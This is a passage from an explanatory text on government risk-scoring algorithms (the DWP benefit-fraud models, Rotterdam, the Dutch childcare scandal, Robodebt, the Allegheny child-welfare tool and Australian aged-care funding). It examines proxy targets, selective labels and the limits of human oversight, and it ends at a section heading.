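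Errors by claimants and officials account for a large part of the money overpaid in benefits in Britain. Overpayments came to 3.2 percent of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). A minister told the UK Parliament in October that fraud stood at 2.2 percent. For the year to March 2025, Tax Research's *Why does the government tackle benefit fraud and ignore tax cheats* (2025) quotes official estimates of £6.5 billion for fraud, £1.9 billion for claimants' errors and £1.0 billion for officials' errors.

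Honest mistakes are more common among people whose circumstances keep changing. Suppose 2 percent of both casual and salaried workers commit fraud, but 18 percent of casual workers make a mistake, compared with 3 percent of salaried workers. A model trained on incorrect payments will give casual workers a risk score of 20 percent and salaried workers 5 percent. Anyone who reads the score as a risk of fraud will think casual workers are four times as likely to commit it. The label lacks discriminant validity because it picks up mistakes as well as fraud.

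The same label would suit an agency that wanted only to correct payments, including those that were too low. Such an agency should check casual workers' payments first. The label becomes a poor proxy for fraud when an agency treats the people it selects as suspects.

### When one group is checked twice as often

Selective investigation can distort the records even if investigators never confuse fraud with error. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants, and 5 percent of each group commit fraud. The agency checks a random 10 percent of group A and a random 20 percent of group B, and its investigators detect every fraud among the people they check.

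| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 100 |
| Honest people checked | 950 | 1,900 |
| Frauds found as a share of all claimants | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Frauds found as a share of those checked | 5% | 5% |

If the designers label everyone without a recorded fraud as honest, the model rates group B as twice as risky. Suppose the agency then uses all 3,000 of next year's checks on group B. It will find 150 frauds there and none in group A, so the recorded fraud rates become 1.5 percent for group B and zero for group A. The new records seem to confirm the model's ranking, although people in the two groups still behave the same way.

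Training only on people who were checked would solve the problem here, because both groups have a rate of 5 percent in the last row, but only if the agency chose people at random within each group, as it did in this example. If investigators had checked people in group A only after a strong tip-off, they might have found 200 frauds in 1,000 checks. The model would then learn that group A was four times as risky as group B. This problem is called selective labels, and the designers can't correct it unless they know how investigators chose each case.

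### Advances of Universal Credit

People waiting for their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since May 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests for fraud risk. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP holds payment on requests that score above a threshold until a caseworker has reviewed them. Caseworkers do not see the score or know that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes some low-risk requests into those they review.

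Public descriptions of the label vary. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, mentions "historic Advances outcome data". A referral means someone suspected fraud, and an outcome is what a caseworker decided about the request, but neither proves that the claimant intended fraud.

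DWP's fairness assessment in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counted a referral as correct if a caseworker refused the advance. If a caseworker refused an honest person who could not find the right document, the refusal would count as a successful detection. The audit office says DWP also feeds review outcomes back into the model, so a mistaken refusal can affect who gets referred later.

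DWP compared how often the model referred different groups in 2024–25 and how often those referrals led to a refusal. A figure of 2 in the table means twice the rate of the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Refusal rate after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
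| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 55 to 65 were almost three times as likely to be referred as people aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers refused a much smaller share of the older group's requests. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older claimants and non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain it. DWP still judged that there was "minimal concern" about discrimination.

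DWP considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. By this standard, the result for couples was good. But referred requests from couples were only about a quarter as likely to be refused as those from single people. Since the refusal rate for single people can't exceed 100 percent, caseworkers must have approved at least 76 percent of the referred requests from couples. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the model refers couples almost as often as single people.

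The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. The audit office treats them as a group the model refers too often, but caseworkers refuse their referred requests at almost the same rate as those of UK nationals. This could mean that the model has found more fraudulent requests among non-UK nationals. It could also mean that caseworkers wrongly refuse more of their requests, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check. The refusal rate can't show which explanation is right because it depends on the caseworkers' decisions.

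DWP assured the IMA, a body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). Other features could still produce the difference if they are related to nationality.

Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International argued that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, in evidence quoted in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). DWP has since written to Parliament about a further assessment (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 10 July 2026).

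### How much fraud the advances model finds

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a control group. It divides the refusal rate for high-risk requests by the refusal rate in the control group, which is a sample of high-risk and low-risk requests. DWP writes that it combined the two kinds "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2, even if caseworkers approved every low-risk request. DWP may mean that it sampled the same percentage of each kind, or it may have adjusted the figures afterwards.

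The ratio also doesn't show how many honest people the model refers. If caseworkers refused 2 percent of the control group, they would refuse 5.8 percent of high-risk requests and approve the other 94 percent. If they refused 30 percent of the control group, they would refuse 87 percent of high-risk requests. The ratio is 2.9 in both cases, but the model would burden many more honest claimants in the first.

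The model's direct savings have been small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years through about 7,000 refusals. DWP pays about 1.4 million advances a year. It can't say whether the model has paid for itself because it doesn't separate the model's costs from other spending on data analysis. Schofield credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more fraud, but said DWP had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. Its estimate of that fraud for 2024–25 ranged from nothing to £60 million.

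### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

DWP has a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, that checks existing Universal Credit claims. An agent asks for evidence, and claimants who don't provide it within two weeks may have their payments suspended. By March 2025, staff had completed 1,149,940 reviews and found something wrong in 21 percent of them, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). That 21 percent includes underpayments, and DWP does not count fraud separately.

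In December 2024 a minister said that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scores to select cases for these reviews, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). DWP chose cases using simple rules and picked some at random. It is now testing a model to select them, and IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that researchers had warned of disadvantages for some claimants. Internal documents on a series of earlier pilot tools also showed disparities between groups, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

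If DWP trains the new model on past reviews, the label will probably be whether an agent found an incorrect payment. Most of those records would come from claims that matched the old rules, so the model could miss the same errors the rules missed. The randomly chosen reviews would be especially valuable as training data.

The old rules may be no better than random selection at finding incorrect claims. In 2024–25, 20 percent of the claims selected for the reviews were incorrect, compared with 24 percent in DWP's random sample for its annual statistics. DWP told the National Audit Office that the figures are hard to compare because the reviews look for larger errors, while the statistics count any error of 10p or more. A fairer test would compare rule-selected reviews with random ones in the same programme, using the same definition of an error.

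### Rotterdam and the Dutch childcare benefit

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score people on welfare and decide whom to investigate. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data for *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The designers had trained it on 12,707 past investigations, using 315 features that included age, sex and fluency in Dutch. The label was whether an investigation had found a breach of the rules, and it did not separate deliberate fraud from mistakes.

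Investigators had not chosen all the people in the training data at random, so Rotterdam's model could learn whom investigators tended to suspect as well as how claimants behaved. It tended to give higher scores to women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch. A high score could lead to a home visit and questions about a person's bank statements. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office warned about possible bias. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer fraud model but abandoned it after a pilot.

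The harm in the national childcare benefit system was much greater. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the designers trained the model on past applications marked correct or incorrect. The model also considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory. The reviewers did not know why an application had received a high score.

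Much of the damage came from how officials responded to mistakes. A parent who had missed a small part of their own contribution to childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an ordinary repayment plan. Most of these accusations later proved unjustified. Families lost homes and jobs, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in January 2021.

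The model was only part of the problem. Officials had also stopped payments to whole groups of parents, without using any score, because they suspected a childcare agency. Even a perfect predictor of incorrect applications would have sent honest parents into a system that treated small mistakes as fraud.

### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule instead of a trained model. Between 2015 and 2019, it compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office to find people who might have been overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, which the annual figure did not show. If the person did not supply the missing details, the system divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and used the average as a proxy for actual fortnightly income.

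Dan is a hypothetical casual worker, and the benefit rules in this example are simplified. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Dan earns $1,000 a fortnight on a building site for half the year and claims nothing. The work then ends, and he correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
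|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $300 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $3,900 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $2,600 |

Dan's annual income of $13,000 is correct, but averaging understates his income by $500 in each fortnight he worked and overstates it by $500 in each fortnight he did not. These errors cancel out over the year, but the system calculates his debt only from the fortnights when he claimed benefits. Averaging would not have harmed someone with a steady wage, so the rule worked worst for people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

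The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow its method of calculating debts, but the scheme went ahead. The commission found that it unfairly made people disprove debts, sometimes years later, when they no longer had their payslips. The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

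When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but staff usually looked for other evidence, such as employer records. Robodebt removed most of these checks, which were the step most likely to have revealed that Dan was unemployed.

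### Would untargeted checks be worse?

DWP defends the advances model mainly by arguing that the alternatives would burden more honest people. It previously required every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. With the model, most people avoid the appointment. If a request is referred and a caseworker approves it, the claimant typically waits one extra day.

In an invented example, an agency receives 100,000 requests and its model flags 5,000 of them. Ten percent of the flagged requests (500) and 1 percent of the others (950) are fraudulent, for a total of 1,450.

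| | Frauds found | Honest people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Check the 5,000 flagged requests | 500 | 4,500 |
| Check 5,000 at random | about 73 | about 4,927 |
| Check about 34,500 at random | about 500 | about 34,000 |
| Check everyone | 1,450 | 98,550 |

The agency would have to check over seven times as many honest people to find 500 frauds by random checking as it would using the model. But if it has staff for only 5,000 checks with either method, the model checks only about 427 (9 percent) fewer honest people than random checking would. The model's main advantage is then finding more fraud. The honest people it checks may also come from the same few groups each year, whereas random checks would spread the burden.

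Even when a model finds more fraud than chance would, most of the people it flags may be innocent. In 2021, DWP reviewed 900,000 pandemic-era Universal Credit claims that it considered at risk and found something wrong in 11 percent, as Rightsnet (2021) reports. The review uncovered £400 million in incorrect payments, but about 800,000 of the claims were in order.

Agencies also argue that a human decides each case, which does protect people. DWP's caseworkers can approve a request the model wrongly flagged, and they don't see the score, so it can't sway them directly. But by the time a caseworker reviews a request, an honest person has already been asked for documents, and caseworkers can't find fraud in requests that nobody referred. If DWP later uses a caseworker's decision as a label, any mistake in it also becomes part of the evidence that the model works.

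### Testing the claim with a random sample

In the example, the agency would know about the 500 frauds caseworkers found among the flagged requests, but not the other 950. To estimate how many it missed, it could check 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests. If 10 were fraudulent, the best estimate would be 950 frauds among all 95,000 unflagged requests, or about two thirds of all fraud. Because the sample contains only 10 frauds, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about half to over three quarters. A larger sample would narrow that range, and the agency would need one to compare small groups.

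Checking the random sample would burden 990 honest people out of 1,000. This is a modest addition to the 4,500 honest people the model already flags, and without the sample the agency could not tell whether the burden on those 4,500 is justified. The agency could also use the results to retrain the model. Each randomly checked request represents 95 unflagged ones, so the designers would give it 95 times the weight of a flagged request. This corrects for the agency's habit of looking mainly where it expects to find fraud.

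The comparison would be fair only if the same staff checked both kinds of request to the same standard, without knowing which was which. DWP's control group already meets part of this condition. Staff would also have to record why they refused a request, with separate categories for official error, honest mistakes, missing documents and evidence of intent. A second team could recheck some refusals, so that the first caseworker's judgement was not the only measure of success. The agency could then publish the number of people in each category as well as the ratio between the model and the control group.

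Officials could have used a simpler test for Robodebt. Before sending any notices, they could have checked a random sample of a few hundred calculated debts by obtaining fortnightly pay records from the employers and recalculating each debt. In Dan's case, the records would have shown no wages in any of the 13 fortnights for which he claimed benefits.

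## Whether caseworkers correct misleading scores

A caseworker reviewing a person's file may face a *wrong score*, caused by a mistake in that person's data or in the calculation, or a *wrong target*, where the model predicts something other than what the programme needs to know. Suppose a clerk entered one month of arrears instead of three for Ruth Ames, the applicant in the rent arrears example. A caseworker with her rent statement can see the mistake, correct it and run the model again. A wrong target affects everyone's score. The city's model gives low scores to families who will move in with relatives, even if every entry in their files is accurate.

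A caseworker who knows that a mother is about to lose her flat and go to her sister's may think a score of 0.08 is too low. But she can't tell from one file whether the model lacks a fact about this mother or predicts the wrong outcome for everyone. What happens to the mother later won't settle it either, since about 8 in 100 people with that score should enter the shelter if the model is right. To find a wrong target, someone has to compare many cases.

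### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Much of the evidence on how caseworkers use risk scores comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose hotline records Coston and colleagues also used. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener notes the allegation, looks up the family in county records and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Staff must investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score.

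*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018. It combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated. Staff saw the higher of the two scores or, for a family with several children, the highest score of any child. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen labelled an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor could override this by documenting the reasons.

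Neither outcome is the same as harm to a child. A repeat report shows only that someone contacted the county again, and parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly. A placement is an official decision, which can be mistaken. If nobody notices that a child is being hurt, both labels may be 0. Both labels also partly reflect whether the county investigated, a problem called decision dependency.

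### When a software fault produced wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made some database queries return zeros instead of a family's correct information. Because the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The data covered 11,802 calls in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

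Staff often corrected for scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of children whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. This seems to have been reasonable, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated children whose scores were too low, and for 15 percent of the others in that range.

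Caseworkers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated children with inflated scores about as often as children with correct scores. When the screen displayed a message that an investigation was mandatory, they investigated 66 percent of children overall and 57 percent of those whose correct score would not have triggered the message.

Staff did not need to notice the fault to do this. They had heard the caller and could look up the correct records themselves, so a screener who never looked at the score might have made similar decisions. But staff did not ignore the tool. After the launch, the share of children they investigated stayed at about 45 percent overall, but rose from 58 to 71 percent among children with a correct placement score of at least 18. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had learned to make these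 decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might rely on it more.

The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated. If the tool had the wrong target, even the "correct" scores would be misleading, and staff who followed them would appear to have done well. The results are good evidence that people with access to the original records can catch data faults, but do not show whether they can correct a wrong target.

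### Racial disparities with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of at least 15. They reported that under this policy, staff would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

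In April 2022, county employees told the researchers that the county's own analysis used a different dataset and different rules for excluding cases, and that some identification numbers contained errors. The county sent new data, and the researchers repeated their work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the revised figures.

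| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Hypothetical: every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Hypothetical: only "mandatory" scores | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The main finding held, since the gap was still much smaller in the staff's decisions than under the hypothetical policy. Under that policy, about 59 percent of these children would have been investigated, compared with 47 percent under the staff's decisions. The higher investigation rate does not explain the whole difference, because investigating only the "mandatory" cases would still have produced a larger gap than the staff's decisions did.

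The county never let the tool decide alone, so staff prevented a disparity that full automation would have caused. The disparity in their own decisions hardly changed after the county introduced the tool. A smaller gap also does not prove that staff chose the right families, because need may differ between the groups.

Accuracy doesn't settle that question, because revising the data reversed the result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the staff for 46.5 percent. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. They had also measured accuracy by later reports and placements, the kinds of outcome the tool predicts. They compare this to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing".

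In 2021, the researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors to find out what the staff were trying to do. Nine of the thirteen said the tool scored families with a long history of contact with public services too high, and families with little contact too low. In one case the researchers watched, a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times had a score of 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Black families tend to have more contact with these services, so discounting that history could reduce the racial gap even if a caseworker paid no attention to race.

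Another report concerned a 15-year-old boy who had not seen a dentist for five years and, according to the caseworker, needed nine root canals. The dentist's office had spent years trying to get him to come in but had not reported the family. The caseworker believed the office had not reported them because the boy was White. If she was right, a model trained on reports would underestimate the risk to children like him.

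Families known to many services may be reported more often because more professionals see them, as people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are arrested more often. Staff noticed this possible problem from seeing many families over several years.

### Workers who disagreed with the tool's target

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe the same staff's views more fully. Many said their job was to decide whether a child was safe now or in the near future, while the tool predicted events over two years. One supervisor mentioned teenagers who had high scores because of their families' records, although the only allegation was that they were missing school.

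Some staff thought the tool's longer view was a useful addition to their own. County managers wanted screeners to consider it, and a deputy director complained in 2018 that they focused on the immediate allegation. Managers and screeners disagreed about what screening was meant to do. If the county wants to prevent harm over two years, staff who consider only immediate danger may be making a mistake, but if the hotline exists to respond to immediate danger, the tool has the wrong time frame. A supervisor can override the score for one family, but that does not settle which purpose is the county's policy.

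The staff had little influence over that choice. Overrides of mandatory investigations came up at monthly meetings, and some staff believed managers were watching how often they made them. They said they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. The system had a field for comments, but staff said the replies tended to defend the score. One complained that "the input does not feel like a two-way street", and some had given up commenting.

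Some of the caseworkers' criticisms were wrong. Several thought that adding people to a report always raised the score, when a larger number of children lowered it. The county had deliberately told them little about how the model worked, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. Kawakami and colleagues provide good evidence that staff can suspect that a model has the wrong target, but an agency would need to check each suspicion against data.

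### What caseworkers say when they see a score

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. The study by Wildeman and three colleagues, which found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, instead used transcripts of the caseworkers' meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The county's tool gave scores from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The transcripts covered 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and those teams were supposed to discuss the report before looking at the score.

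When the score matched their decision, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone questioning such a score. Mid-range scores gave the caseworkers no clear direction, and one called them "useless". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score had later been removed, but the teams discussed only the score.

When the score contradicted their judgment, the caseworkers usually explained why the tool might be wrong. They argued that it put too much weight on old records or on facts such as alcohol use, or that it lacked information about the current report. The last criticism was correct, since the tool did not use the report. But the caseworkers often misunderstood what data it did use. Some expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool had no such data.

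Only two decisions changed because of a score. The scores were 16 and 20, and in both cases the team became more cautious about dropping the matter. The researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, although a sample this small could miss a modest one. They recorded the meetings soon after the tool was introduced, and the county has since changed it.

This pattern would make it hard for caseworkers to notice that a tool predicts the wrong outcome. They looked for faults when a score surprised them, but a bad proxy can also produce scores they expect. If the team underestimates the danger to a child with few records and the tool's score is also too low, the score will reassure them.

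### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments treat a human decision-maker as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that took this approach. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that such rules can make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

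The argument starts from the purpose of the rules, which is to let an agency use a system that may be inaccurate, biased or inflexible on the understanding that a person will catch its mistakes. The rules therefore protect the public only if people can catch those mistakes.

Green argues that people usually can't correct a system's mistakes. One reason is *automation bias*, or undue deference to a system's output. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces the problem without removing it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. People who reject a system's advice may also make things worse. US judges have often detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended for release, and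 have treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

If the reviewer is not an effective safeguard, a rule requiring human oversight reassures the public without protecting it, and lets an agency defend a system that nobody would trust to work alone. Green's main example is a Wisconsin court ruling that allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing as long as judges used their own discretion. The court noted that the defendant would have received the same sentence without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be reliable.

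The rule can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, who had not chosen it.

Finally, Green argues that even perfect supervision would not justify every system. A supervisor could correct every inaccurate prediction, and the system would still do what its designers built it to do. If they chose the wrong target, correcting its predictions would not fix that, as the Oracle Test showed for the city's shelter model.

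Green would keep people involved in decisions, but proposes that agencies first justify using the system at all and test whether staff can supervise it, and then seek public approval before adopting it.

### How well the argument holds up

Studies often find that people supervise systems badly, but there are exceptions. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study of wrong scores as one, and the Colorado caseworkers deferred to their tool very little. Much of the evidence of poor supervision comes from laboratory tasks, police work and courts, where people may have less information or time. But the hospital doctors in the 2019 study of health spending also did little to reduce the bias in patient selection. How well people supervise a system seems to depend on the setting, which supports Green's demand for a test before each use.

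Newer studies suggest that a score can also improve decisions without replacing staff judgement. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or entered foster care, while little changed for the others. The researchers found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence of wider racial disparities. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment, found that access to a score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

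These results are serious evidence that scores and human discretion can work well together. However, they do not directly measure automation bias, which would require knowing when the score was wrong, and they do not rule out a poor target. A fall in later reports is encouraging, but a report is an imperfect sign of harm, and moving a child into foster care may itself make another report less likely. If a model predicts foster care placement, as Allegheny's does, placements that staff make because of high scores will also make those scores look more accurate.

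Green's claim about reassurance is harder to test. The examples show officials using human oversight to defend questionable systems, but they can't show how often agencies would have rejected those systems without the rules. Some agencies might instead have automated the decisions completely. Human review also has benefits that accuracy figures don't measure, such as giving someone a chance to explain a mistake in their file. But this protects them only if the reviewer can act on the explanation, and assessors in Australia's aged care system cannot override the funding result.

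### Using disagreement to find a bad target

Caseworkers' objections become much more useful when an agency collects them. A *disagreement log* records the score, the caseworker's own judgement, the reason for any difference and what happened to the person later. Scattered objections may reflect individual mistakes or unusual circumstances, but if many caseworkers agree that scores for the same kind of case are too high, or too low, the agency should investigate.

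Suppose the city's caseworkers mark the scores of 120 of the 1,800 unsuccessful applications as too low. The most common reason they give is that the family will move in with relatives. The average score for these applications is 0.08, so the model predicts that about 10 of the 120 households will enter the shelter. A year later, the city finds exactly 10 of them in the register, so by that measure the caseworkers were wrong to call the scores too low.

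But the city also telephones the families and finds that another 50 have lost their homes and moved in with relatives, which brings the total to half of the marked households. It then telephones 120 randomly chosen unsuccessful applicants whom caseworkers did not mark and finds that only 9 have lost theirs. The caseworkers had recognised a danger that neither the scores nor the register reflected.

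Different faults leave different patterns:

| Findings for a group of disputed low scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in the files raises the scores | The scores were wrong |
| The recorded outcome is more common than the scores predicted | The model lacks information that caseworkers have |
| The recorded outcome matches the scores, but a separate measure shows more harm | The target is wrong |
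| The recorded outcome matches the scores, and a separate measure shows no extra harm | The caseworkers were mistaken |

The agency should make these comparisons for groups, since one person's outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If an objection leads to help, the agency also has to account for decision dependency, because the help can change the outcome. This problem does not arise in the city example, because none of the marked households received money.

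If staff record a judgement only after they see a score, the score may already have influenced them, and they may not bother to comment on one in the middle of the range. The agency could, at least in a random sample of cases, ask for a judgement before it shows the score, as Douglas County's procedure did. Green notes that making a preliminary decision can also help people use a system's advice better.

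Another option is to hide the score in some cases and compare the decisions made with and without it. This happened by accident in a large US county studied by Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), where a technical limitation meant staff could see scores in morning sessions but not in the afternoon.

The log should identify the caseworker as well as the case. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely to call for an investigation than junior workers who saw the same score. If senior staff handle most cases of one type, those cases could have many disagreements with the score even if the model scores them correctly. The agency can check for this by comparing how the same worker responds to different types of case.

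An agency without a log may be able to check scores against old case notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examined the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 US states have adopted. The model's scores often did not match caseworkers' notes about risk in the same families. A mismatch does not prove the notes right, but reviewers can examine the cases where the two disagree.

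Staff will record objections only if doing so is safe and worthwhile. In Allegheny County, some staff had stopped giving feedback, so few comments would not have meant they were satisfied. An agency could encourage feedback by keeping the log separate from performance reviews and telling staff what it learned from their objections. Someone also needs the authority to change the target if the evidence shows it was poorly chosen.

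Even a careful log covers only people who come to the agency's attention, because a child nobody reports has no score for a caseworker to question.

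## Australian aged care funding without an assessor override

Supervisors in Allegheny County could override the tool's "mandatory" label if they documented their reasons. In Australia, the assessors who work out how much home care an older person needs have had no similar power over funding since 1 November 2025. They enter their findings in a government application, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm sets the funding level, which they cannot raise even if they think it is too low.

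### From the interview to a funding level

The change came with Support at Home, a programme that helps older people stay at home. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year at launch, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the home care company Mable.

An assessor interviews the person, which can take up to three hours in a complex case. About 24 percent of assessments take place by telephone. The assessor answers set questions and can use up to 11 clinically validated tests of abilities such as mobility and memory. Assessors can also type notes to help them write a support plan. Officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm does not use these notes, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

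Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their current help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

A separate algorithm assigns a priority that affects how long the person waits, with target waits ranging from one month to seven or eight months after the assessment. The median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days, according to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026).

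An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. When Senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson of the department replied that delegates check that the answers accurately represent the person. Delegates can't change the level that follows from those answers.

### How the department built the classification

In 2022, assessors tried an early version of the tool on actors who played older people. A three-month trial starting in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, which the department planned to use to build the funding classification.

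The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data. Assessors had seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Taylor Fry did not examine the model built from the data. It mainly considered whether the data could support a classification that would operate alongside human funding decisions. Its scope did not include whether the system could replace the human decision-maker. It advised running the system for a period without directly affecting funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

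The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. But Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that no outside clinician, care provider or advocacy group audited the final version's results before the launch. The department's secretary, Blair Comley, told senators in June 2026 that the algorithm had been validated at several stages of its design, and that it was difficult to quantify how closely the final version matched the one the department had tested.

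These accounts do not establish what the algorithm was designed to predict. Its third layer uses regression equations, which its designers must have fitted to some outcome, possibly past service use, cost, or experts' judgements of need. The trial recorded which services assessors recommended, and the department was still working out how to translate those services into funding. This suggests that the outcome may have been based partly on assessors' judgements, but the released papers are heavily redacted and do not confirm this.

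Reviewers would know better what to look for if they knew which proxy for need the designers used. If it was past service use, the equations could underestimate the needs of people in areas with few providers. If it was assessors' recommendations, the equations could miss any needs that assessors commonly overlooked. However, none of the evidence shows that the department chose a bad proxy.

In October 2025, a departmental official wrote in an email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". In the same email, the official explained that the published rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations. The department published more information about the classification on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not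 yet tell if it was detailed enough for independent experts to recalculate people's results.

### Why the government removed the override

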